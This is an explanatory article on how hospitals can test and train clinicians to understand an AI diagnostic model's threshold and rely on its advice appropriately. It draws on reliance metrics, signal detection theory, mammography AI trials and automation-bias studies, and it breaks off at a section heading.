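Few clinicians have taken a test like this. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, 11 dementia experts in Sweden studied a model's diagnoses of five patients, then predicted whether it would classify each of five more as healthy or as having mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They got 35 of 55 predictions right (64%), compared with about a third for guessing. But the model had diagnosed the first five patients correctly, so the experts could do fairly well by diagnosing the next five themselves and assuming the model's diagnoses would match.

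Correct predictions can also rest on wrong ideas. Two of the experts who correctly predicted one diagnosis thought neuropsychological tests had supported it, but those tests had counted against it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of an algorithm's outputs even though their idea of its objective had little or nothing to do with the real one. Predictions based on a wrong idea may fail on new kinds of case, which is another reason to include such cases in the test.

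The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of whether someone knows the threshold. The invented nodule finder flags 18% of ordinary X-rays, so a radiologist who always predicted "no flag" would be right 82% of the time. How her predictions change with the score is a more useful measure.

### Fitting a curve to the predictions

A clinician who knows the threshold will rarely predict a flag for X-rays that score well below 0.30 and will nearly always predict one for X-rays that score well above it. A logistic curve describes the change between the two:

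chance that she predicts a flag = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)/w))

Here s is the model's score, t is her perceived threshold and w measures how uncertain she is about it. At a score of t, she is equally likely to predict a flag or no flag. The chance that she predicts a flag rises from 25% at t − 1.1w to 75% at t + 1.1w. Standard statistical software finds the values of t and w that best fit her answers.

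Suppose a radiologist's curve has a perceived threshold of 0.42 and a blur of 0.04:

| Score | Chance that she predicts a flag | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% | No flag |
| 0.30 | 5% | Flag |
| 0.35 | 15% | Flag |
| 0.42 | 50% | Flag |
| 0.50 | 88% | Flag |

The 60 test X-rays are not ideal for fitting this curve, because many score between 0.25 and 0.35 and few score near 0.42. The hospital can add X-rays without establishing who had a nodule, because a prediction test needs only the model's scores. With 60 X-rays whose scores are spread evenly from 0.15 to 0.75, the estimate of her threshold would have a margin of error of about ±0.04. With 20, the margin would be about ±0.07. Her blur is harder to measure, and even with 60 X-rays it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.06.

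No radiologist will have a blur of zero, because spots that look alike can get different scores. The hospital can roughly estimate the lowest realistic blur from the people who know the model best. If a radiologist's curve is nearly flat, she is close to guessing, and her perceived threshold means very little.

### What a wrong threshold leads to

The radiologist who expects the model to flag only X-rays that score 0.42 or higher will often be surprised. Suppose that 30 X-rays in every 1,000 score from 0.35 to just under 0.42, and that eight of those patients have a nodule. Together with the 31 X-rays just above the threshold, these make 61 flags she doesn't expect, a third of the model's flags. Twelve of the 61 patients have a nodule.

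She may decide that these flags are mistakes and dismiss them all. That would avoid 49 false alarms but lose the model's help with 12 nodules. Since the hospital counts one miss as equal to nine false alarms, the net loss equals six to seven missed nodules per 1,000 patients.

She may instead trust the flags too much. If the threshold were 0.42, the model would flag 119 X-rays, 78 of them from patients with a nodule, so a flag would mean a 66% chance of a nodule rather than the true 50%. If the software doesn't show scores, she could order CT scans for faint spots because she thinks the model flags only obvious ones.

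Her mistake would also lead her to expect a nodule in about one in 40 patients without a flag, when the true figure is about one in 80, so she might investigate some of them needlessly. A colleague who expects flags to start at 0.20 would take a missing flag to mean a score under 0.20, so an unflagged X-ray that scored 0.28 would reassure him too much.

### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

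To test how a clinician uses the model, the hospital records her decision before and after she sees its output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which she switches to the correct answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she keeps the correct answer, out of those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong.

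Both rates leave out cases where her first answer matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the model or on herself. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took this approach. Another ten considered only the advice and the final answer. By that method, a radiologist who overlooks a nodule that the model also missed has over-relied on the model, even though it never changed her mind.

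Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance), and kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave up correct answers 28.1% of the time, almost as often as wrong ones, so they were mostly keeping their first answers. The researchers instead interpret the 71.9% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

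When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, a gap of about eight percentage points, compared with about one without highlighting. Their average trust in the AI was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it.

A hospital should report both rates, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often but were worse at keeping their own correct answers. A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.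 When most advice is right, people can raise the score just by following more of it.

Neither rate shows how good the final decisions are, and *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) argues for measuring that separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that connects them. If a person is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, then

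final accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × self-reliance + (1 − H) × A × AI reliance

Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time. Her final accuracy would be 83% with the hotel participants' rates of 30% and 72%, but 90% if she always copied the model. Always copying would reduce her self-reliance to zero, so a low rate isn't always a sign of poor decisions. However, accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, while the hospital doesn't consider them equally bad.

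### Following too often or following the wrong flags

A radiologist can lose accuracy by following the model too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose a test produces 100 disagreements in which the radiologist first saw no nodule and the model flagged one. Fifty flags are in open lung, where the model is right 40 times. The other 50 are near a nipple, where it is right only ten times. The ideal decision-maker can't know which individual flags are wrong, so she follows every flag in open lung and none near a nipple, which gives 80 right answers. Always following the model, or never following it, gives 50, so careful use of the model can add at most 30.

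Two radiologists fall short of this in different ways:

| | Ideal | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags followed in open lung | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Flags followed near a nipple | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Right answers | 80 | 50 | 62 |
| Most right answers possible when following that many flags | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Reliance loss is the share of the 30 lost by following too many or too few flags. B's is (80 − 62)/30, or 60%. B already prefers the better flags but needs to follow fewer. Discrimination loss is the share lost by following the wrong flags. A's is (80 − 50)/30, or 100%. A follows the right number of flags but needs to learn about nipple shadows.

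The ideal decision-maker's relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are both 80%. Some of the model's errors are impossible to spot, so it would be unfair to mark a clinician down for missing them.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reanalyze an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust it less would hardly have helped.

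The main difficulty is deciding what an ideal decision-maker could have known. Guo and colleagues treated every question as unique in their main analysis, which makes the ideal decision-maker too good and exaggerates the discrimination loss, although a coarser analysis supported the same conclusions. A hospital can sort its cases into a few recognisable kinds, as in the example, but it will need results from many clinicians to get enough disagreements of each kind.

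The result also depends on how the hospital scores errors. If it counts one miss as equal to nine false alarms, its cut-off is 10%, and a flag near a nipple, with a 20% chance of being a nodule, is above it. The best policy is then to follow all 100 flags rather than choose among them.

### Better discrimination or a different cut-off

Training may also make a radiologist report more nodules without making her any better at recognising them. Signal detection theory can separate the two. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, the theory assumes that each case provides some amount of evidence, with more on average when the disease is present, and that the reader gives a positive answer whenever the evidence exceeds her cut-off. Two numbers describe her performance:

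d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means disease is better distinguished from health, and a higher c means a stricter cut-off.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI. The results below are for two readers after discussion. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas.

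| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| With AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

With the AI, the readers became both stricter and better at discriminating, so their d′ rose even though their sensitivity fell. If they had only become stricter, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 60% at a specificity of 86%. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on how one weighs finding 23 fewer cancers against raising 71 fewer false alarms.

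The cut-off can also move while accuracy stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received AI recommendations were about as accurate as people using a different design, but needed less evidence before they confirmed a suspect. A hospital that compared only accuracy would miss this difference. Specificity alone can also mislead, because it depends on both discrimination and the cut-off. Two of the six ultrasound examiners in Pillong and colleagues' study had lower discrimination and a looser cut-off than the best examiner, and would need help with both.

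A radiologist who uses the nodule finder well should have a looser cut-off for flagged X-rays than for unflagged ones. A flag multiplies the odds of a nodule by nine, so she needs only a ninth as much evidence from her own reading as she would without the model. When the model doesn't flag an X-ray, she needs about nine times as much evidence as she would without the model. The ideal difference between her cut-offs is smaller than these figures imply, because she and the model read the same image, but the hospital can still check that her cut-off moves in the right direction. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) reports that people in such experiments usually adjust their cut-offs too little, which researchers call "sluggish beta".

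The prediction test is a better guide than a rise in d′ to whether a radiologist understands the model, because she could raise her d′ by copying the model if it performs better than she does.

### Trust can fall while accuracy rises

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they only weakly predict what people will do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow an AI's recommendations, but the scores explained only about 18% of the variation between people.

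*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them. Each participant received three examinations from a set of 21, all of arms or hands. They looked for disease or injury first without AI, then with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with its diagnosis and a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and it gave one of its wrong diagnoses a confidence of 99.3%.

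The table compares results before any AI feedback with those after the AI's diagnosis. The trust ratings come from the start and end of the study.

| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all examinations | 49.9% → 54.3% | 57.4% → 64.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 44.3% → 57.3% | 50.5% → 65.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 59.0% → 49.4% | 68.6% → 64.3% |
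| Said the diagnosis had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Trust, from 0 to 5 | 4.1 → 3.4 | 3.9 → 3.2 |

Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points among both students and qualified radiographers, while overall accuracy rose. Losing some trust in such a poor AI was reasonable, but it didn't protect people from its errors. Despite the equal loss of trust, the AI's wrong diagnoses lowered the students' accuracy by more than twice as much as the radiographers'.

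The heat map didn't help. Accuracy across both groups was 52.2% without it and 52.8% with it. On examinations that showed disease or injury, accuracy fell significantly after people saw the heat map.

Some of the gain from the AI's diagnosis may have come from seeing more images. Participants gave their earlier answers one image at a time, but they had seen every image in the examination by the time they received the diagnosis. They also used their own devices, and 43% of them took part on a phone. Each participant completed only three examinations, too few to show whether those who lost the most trust also relied on the AI least. Sixteen people didn't give a final trust rating, which could have affected the averages.

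A hospital can still ask clinicians how much they trust the model, because a very low rating may explain why someone ignores it. But the hospital shouldn't set a pass mark for trust, since there is no correct rating. A better question is "Out of 100 flags, how many do you expect to be right?", which does have a correct answer (50 for the nodule finder).

### What a short test can't show

The nodule finder is wrong on about 19 of the 60 test X-rays. Suppose a radiologist first reads 12 of those correctly, then follows the model's wrong suggestion on three of the 12. Her rate of following wrong advice is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 57%, so she could be misled rarely or more than half the time.

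The other reliance rate, relative AI reliance, may be based on even fewer cases. If her first reading was wrong on eight X-rays that the model got right, and she switched to the model's answer on five of them, her rate is 63%, with an interval from about 25% to 91%. To measure a rate of 25% to within ten percentage points, the hospital would need about 72 X-rays that she first read correctly and the model got wrong, which at the same proportions would require a test of 360 X-rays.

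A clinician who makes no errors of a certain kind in 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, because someone with that rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. For 12 cases with no errors, the estimate is 25% and the exact limit is 22%.

Combining radiologists' results gives a more precise estimate for the department. If 20 radiologists each face 12 wrong suggestions and together follow 60 of the 240, the rate is again 25%. If about 20% of the variation comes from differences between radiologists, the 240 decisions give as much information as about 75 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 15% to 35%. This is precise enough to show whether the training has a serious problem.

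But a department's average doesn't show how individual clinicians differ. A rate of 25% could mean that everyone follows a quarter of the wrong suggestions, or that five people follow all of them and the other 15 follow none. Ranking people by their scores isn't a reliable way to tell which. Even if all 20 had a true rate of exactly 25%, about one of them would follow six or more of the 12 wrong suggestions by chance.

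### Setting a pass mark

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person with the AI is more accurate than either alone. They don't recommend a particular level of reliance, and their own participants didn't meet this standard. The standard is a sensible aim for a department, but 60 X-rays are too few to show whether one radiologist has met it.

The perceived threshold is a better basis for a pass mark because the hospital can calculate how much an error in it would reduce net benefit. If a radiologist acted as though the threshold were 0.25 or 0.35, net benefit would fall by the equivalent of one nodule per 1,000 patients. At 0.42, it would fall by six to seven. The hospital could pass anyone whose perceived threshold is between 0.25 and 0.35. With 60 well-spread X-rays and a blur of 0.04, a radiologist whose true value is 0.30 would pass about 99% of the time, and one whose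 true value is 0.42 would almost never pass.

Pass marks based on a percentage of right answers are much less reliable in short tests. The table shows how often people would pass if the mark were 80%:

| True accuracy | Passes with 20 cases | Passes with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 2% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% |

With 20 cases, nearly a quarter of people whose true accuracy is only 70% would pass, and more than a third of those exactly at the required level would fail. The hospital can use a short test of decisions to start a conversation, but it shouldn't pass or fail anyone on that test alone. It should also exclude X-rays with doubtful reference answers from the score.

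### When someone fails

The right response depends on which measure was poor. A radiologist with a perceived threshold of 0.42 can look at her curve and then practise on X-rays that score between 0.30 and 0.42. If she predicts the flags well but follows too many of them, she needs to review the briefing's instructions. If she follows the wrong ones, she needs more examples of the model's known errors. A low d′ without the model points to a problem with reading chest X-rays, which more practice with the model isn't the best way to fix.

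If several clinicians fail in the same way, there may be a problem with the training. For example, if most of the department has a wide blur, the hospital should recheck whether the threshold depends on features that people can see.

A clinician who retakes the test should get new X-rays, and the hospital should combine the results of all attempts made after the extra training. If it counted only the best attempt, someone with a true accuracy of 70% would have a 56% chance of passing the 20-case test at least once in three tries. Until she passes, the clinician can keep reading X-rays without the model's output.

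## Whether the learning carries over to clinical decisions

A radiologist who predicts the nodule finder's flags well in a test may still use them badly in ordinary work, where nodules are rarer and nobody shows her the answer afterwards. No published study seems to have followed clinicians as they learned one model's threshold and then made decisions about patients. The closest is the arbitration part of the Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS) study, in which Warren and colleagues gave mammogram readers a short course on a model and then had them rule on thousands of its flags.

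### Ruling on a mammography model's flags

The study used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres and replaced the second of two readers with Google's model. Google had set a separate threshold for each centre, using 10,000 cases from each that the study then left out. The model couldn't process the mammograms of about 9% of the women, for example because of breast implants, which left 45,602. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months.

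One centre sent women to arbitration when the two readers disagreed, and the other did so whenever either reader wanted a recall. The researchers applied these rules first to the opinions of the two original human readers and then to the first reader's opinion and the model's output, which produced 8,732 arbitrations. Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, decided these after seeing the current and any earlier mammograms, the original opinions and, when the model was used, its boxes around suspicious areas. Only one reader had used AI before.

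The readers prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 cases from a third centre, each showing the model's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if so, where. They learned the viewing software on another 28 cases. They didn't have to predict anything, and the study didn't test what they had learned about the model. Because thresholds differed between centres, the flags on the practice cases may also have been a poor guide to the flags at their own centre.

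After arbitration, the version with the model was about as accurate as the version with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the model and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without. Both results met the researchers' standard for non-inferiority, which allowed a loss of up to five percentage points. The readers overruled 2,307 (73.8%) of the model's 3,124 false recalls.

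They also overruled 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round, three years later. The table shows how many cancers at least one reader recalled before arbitration and how many were still recalled afterwards, calculated from the published percentages.

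| When the cancer came to light | Two human readers | Human reader and model |
|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Between rounds (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next round (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |

With the model, sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8% at arbitration. Across the last two rows, the model added 73 early warnings to the 51 that human readers gave, and arbitration reduced that advantage to ten.

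The readers seem to have been almost unable to tell the model's correct early warnings from its false alarms. On its own, the model recalled 27% of interval cancers and 29% of next-round cancers, or about 105 women. The readers overruled 80 of those recalls, or about 76%. They overruled a slightly smaller share of the false alarms.

### Why the readers overruled correct recalls

In some of the "correct" recalls, the model marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. For 36 of them, the model's boxes missed the cancer, so the readers were right to dismiss those boxes. For 24, the model marked only the cancer. For 20, it marked the cancer but also drew boxes elsewhere, and for the other four, it marked only one of several cancers. Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern across five screening services. When the model recalled a woman who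 later had an interval cancer, it picked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58%.

The model can draw a box in the right place even when a person can see nothing abnormal inside it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 68.9% of them. A reader who relies on what she sees in the marked area will reject most flags of this kind, even if she knows the model's threshold. It might help her to know how often normal-looking tissue that the model flags turns out to be cancer, which a hospital could measure on old cases and include in its briefing.

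Earlier mammograms may have played a part too. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in arbitrations that involved the model. The readers knew that the model didn't use earlier images, so a spot that hadn't changed gave them a sensible reason to overrule it. But they said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of these cases, only slightly more than the 60% for all the model's arbitrations with earlier images.

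The software also hid the model's scores, so the readers couldn't give more weight to the stronger warnings. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each box.

Training is the hardest explanation to judge. In a survey after the study, 16 of 21 readers trusted the model "somewhat" or not at all. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, most of them harmless), and 12 thought it was unreliable when earlier images existed. Warren and colleagues think that more training, with feedback on outcomes, might help readers see when to trust the model. But every reader had the same preparation, so we can't tell from the study whether the 100 cases helped. They might even have done harm if readers came away thinking that a flag without a visible abnormality is a false alarm.

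It is also unclear whether the readers were wrong to overrule the model. Accepting all the recalls they overruled would have meant about 25 false recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with between four and five in both versions of the workflow after arbitration. Follow-up tests would also have missed some of the 93 cancers, because the model had marked the wrong place. Anyone who thinks the readers should have accepted more of the model's recalls has to argue that finding a cancer up to three years earlier is worth that many needless recalls.

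Panels have been reluctant to act on AI flags in live screening too. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives figures from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. Panels recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. The 22% is high partly because the panels were so selective about which AI flags they acted on. But per 1,000 women flagged, the AI's flags still led to more cancers being found, about ten from 46 recalls, compared with about five from 142 recalls for a single radiologist's flags.

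### Twenty hours of training in AI

Mammogram readers in the AIMS study rejected too many good warnings, at least by the standard of early detection. In another trial, physicians with much longer training accepted bad advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on this trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

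In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

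Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They scored 76.1% on their first-choice diagnoses, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the adjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

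The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but part of it probably arose because the comparison group had good advice on the three flawed cases. A physician who noticed every planted error would still have had to work out the diagnosis alone, while one in the comparison group could read it on the screen. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, physicians with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources only, which suggests how much that help can raise scores. A third group without AI would have shown how far the bad advice lowered physicians' scores below their unaided level.

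Physicians in the earlier trial must also have missed or rejected some good advice, because the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They were sometimes right to depart from its advice, since they did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that ran both trials.

Neither trial can show the effect of the 20-hour course, because every participant took it. The registration for the trial with planted errors, LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a plan for only two groups, both of which would be trained.

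General training of this kind also differs from learning one model's threshold. A course can convince a physician that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but that gives her no reason to doubt one answer more than another. In Guo and colleagues' terms, general caution can correct how often she follows the advice but does little to help her choose which advice to follow. A radiologist who has learned the nodule finder's threshold has a reason to treat a score of 0.32 differently from a score of 0.80, although her knowledge is much narrower and useless for any other product. The trial's disappointing result is therefore weak evidence about whether threshold training would work.

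### Reminders to check the AI

A reminder at the right moment might help where training didn't. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a simple reminder. The study used a Japanese program that collects patients' histories on a tablet in the waiting room and lists ten possible diagnoses. Twenty physicians read 20 of these histories, with three minutes for each, and gave up to three diagnoses of their own. The program's list included the correct diagnosis in ten of the 20 cases.

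For each case, the researchers asked half of the physicians to consider whether the list contained the correct diagnosis and answer yes or no. These physicians diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for those who weren't asked. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers estimate that a proper test would need about 158 participants.

The physicians' answers to the question are more revealing:

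| | Said the diagnosis was listed | Said it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| List contained it (100 answers) | 87 | 13 |
| List didn't contain it (100 answers) | 64 | 36 |

The physicians who had to answer the question could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent, but they said yes three times out of four when the right answer was yes only half the time. Afterwards, they estimated the program's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% among physicians who didn't have to answer it. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, but it may be a sign that repeatedly saying "yes, it's there" could raise trust.

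Physicians who judged a list correctly also made the right diagnosis more often (54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging the list helped them, because someone who already knows that the patient has appendicitis can easily see whether appendicitis is on the list. Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians had no prior information about the program's accuracy. The physicians had also had no practice with feedback, so they had nothing to check the list against.

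A reminder that gives physicians information has done better. In a 2026 trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light beside each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

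According to the registry entry by LUMS, three language models from different companies set the lights by rating their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. In effect, the physicians got a second opinion on every case, so the trial can't show how much the accuracy figure added. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself.

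A similar cue for the nodule finder would take almost no work to add, because the software already calculates the score. It could show "Just above the threshold: about 1 in 8 of these patients has a nodule" beside the flag. A radiologist then wouldn't have to remember the figure from her training.

### Reading when disease is rare

Even a radiologist who remembers everything she learned may read X-rays differently at work, where 10% come from patients with a nodule, compared with 23% in the teaching set. The difference between breast screening and laboratory tasks is far greater. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the screening rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while laboratory tasks often have a target in half of the images.

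People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this by Wolfe and colleagues, in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's cut-offs for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change. Radiologists' and airport screeners' cut-offs shifted about as much as novices' did. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

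A radiologist is right to be somewhat stricter in practice than in the teaching set, because nodules are less common there. The odds of a nodule are 23 to 77 in the teaching set and 1 to 9 in practice, so she should want about 2.7 times as much evidence before reporting one. A reader who moves from a test in which half the cases are cancers to real breast screening should want roughly 300 times as much. The risk is that readers become too strict or stop searching too soon.

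The best evidence from a working clinic comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This was slow enough that the share with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a three-hour laboratory session and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were more common in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), though this difference could be due to chance.

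Those rates give a c of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were stricter with real patients. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.4 versus 1.8, and rarity alone doesn't usually lower it. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, but interruptions and time pressure could still have made the work harder there. A comparison in which only the cancer rate differs is close to impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their real patients had cancer, and a realistic laboratory session would need thousands of normal mammograms.

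Improvements measured in the laboratory may not carry over to clinical practice. Reader studies suggested that older detection software made radiologists more accurate, but large-scale data from routine practice showed no improvement, according to a comment on Topol's newsletter by a co-author of a 2007 study of the software.

### The same threshold can look strict or loose

When a reader's own cut-off changes, a model also looks different to her. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used mammograms that other radiologists had read in routine screening, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The study's radiologists weren't told that half of the women had cancer. When they read without AI, their cut-off was much looser than in the original screening, with a c of about −0.2 compared with 0.9. They also lacked the patients' earlier images and history,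 which probably explains some of their false alarms.

An earlier study had matched the AI's threshold to the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where it would have looked much like the readers' own. It looked strict here because the readers had become so much looser. After they saw its output, they withdrew 168 suspicions, 57 of them in women who had cancer, and added only six.

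With the nodule finder, the change would go in the other direction. Because nodules are common in the practice sessions, a radiologist may report them more readily than usual and decide that the model's threshold is close to hers. A month later, when most of the X-rays she reads are normal, she has become stricter, and the model's flags start to look like mistakes. She may still know exactly how faint a spot the model will flag, but her comparison of the model with herself is out of date. The hospital should therefore base that comparison on her ordinary reports, not on her answers in the practice sessions.

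### Retraining with feedback

Wolfe and colleagues also tried to undo the effect of targets being rare. They interrupted long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each image whether they had been right. According to Caruso and colleagues, the bursts made people more willing to report a target, and they stayed more willing when targets became rare again.

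In the pooled experiments, when targets were rare, feedback after every image led to a larger shift towards strictness than no feedback did. Caruso and colleagues think this happens because nearly all of the feedback then confirms that there was nothing to find.

This complicates the advice to finish the practice sessions with 30 random X-rays. Only about three of them have a nodule, so a radiologist who sees the answer after each one will be told about 27 times that the patient was healthy, just before she starts using the model on patients. The hospital could keep the ordinary mix but hold back the answers until she has read all 30. Feedback at the end of a block had no reliable effect on people's cut-offs, but this finding rests on six estimates from a single publication.

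Bursts move the cut-off, so they raise false alarms along with detections, and the cut-off can move too far. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images didn't raise sensitivity above that of ordinary double reading. These experiments also concern people's own search for targets, so a burst of nodules might restore a radiologist's willingness to report a faint spot without affecting how she responds to the AI model's flags.

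### Forgetting, and never finding out

Nobody seems to have retested clinicians on a model's threshold months after they learned it. In LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the physicians who received planted errors took their test within four days of enrolling. The AIMS readers had no later test of what they knew. The closest evidence is the survey in which eight of 17 pathologists did not mention their briefing's main rule after eight weeks, despite weekly reminders.

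Daily use may be the best protection against forgetting where the threshold is, because every flag is a fresh example. But it could also teach clinicians to trust the model too much. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of being right ten times in a row, and the Dratsch experiment began with ten correct suggestions. Medical Economics reports that doctors' own proficiency may also erode as they rely on AI, and that researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who used it during colonoscopies. A radiologist who was better than the model at spotting nodules behind the heart may no longer be better after a year of using it.

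Above all, the clinician rarely learns how her decisions turned out. She gets an answer if she orders a CT scan, but usually not if she dismisses a flag. If she comes to believe that flags just above the threshold are always false and stops following them up, she may never hear about the few patients who did have a nodule.

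## Starting clinical use and repeating the training

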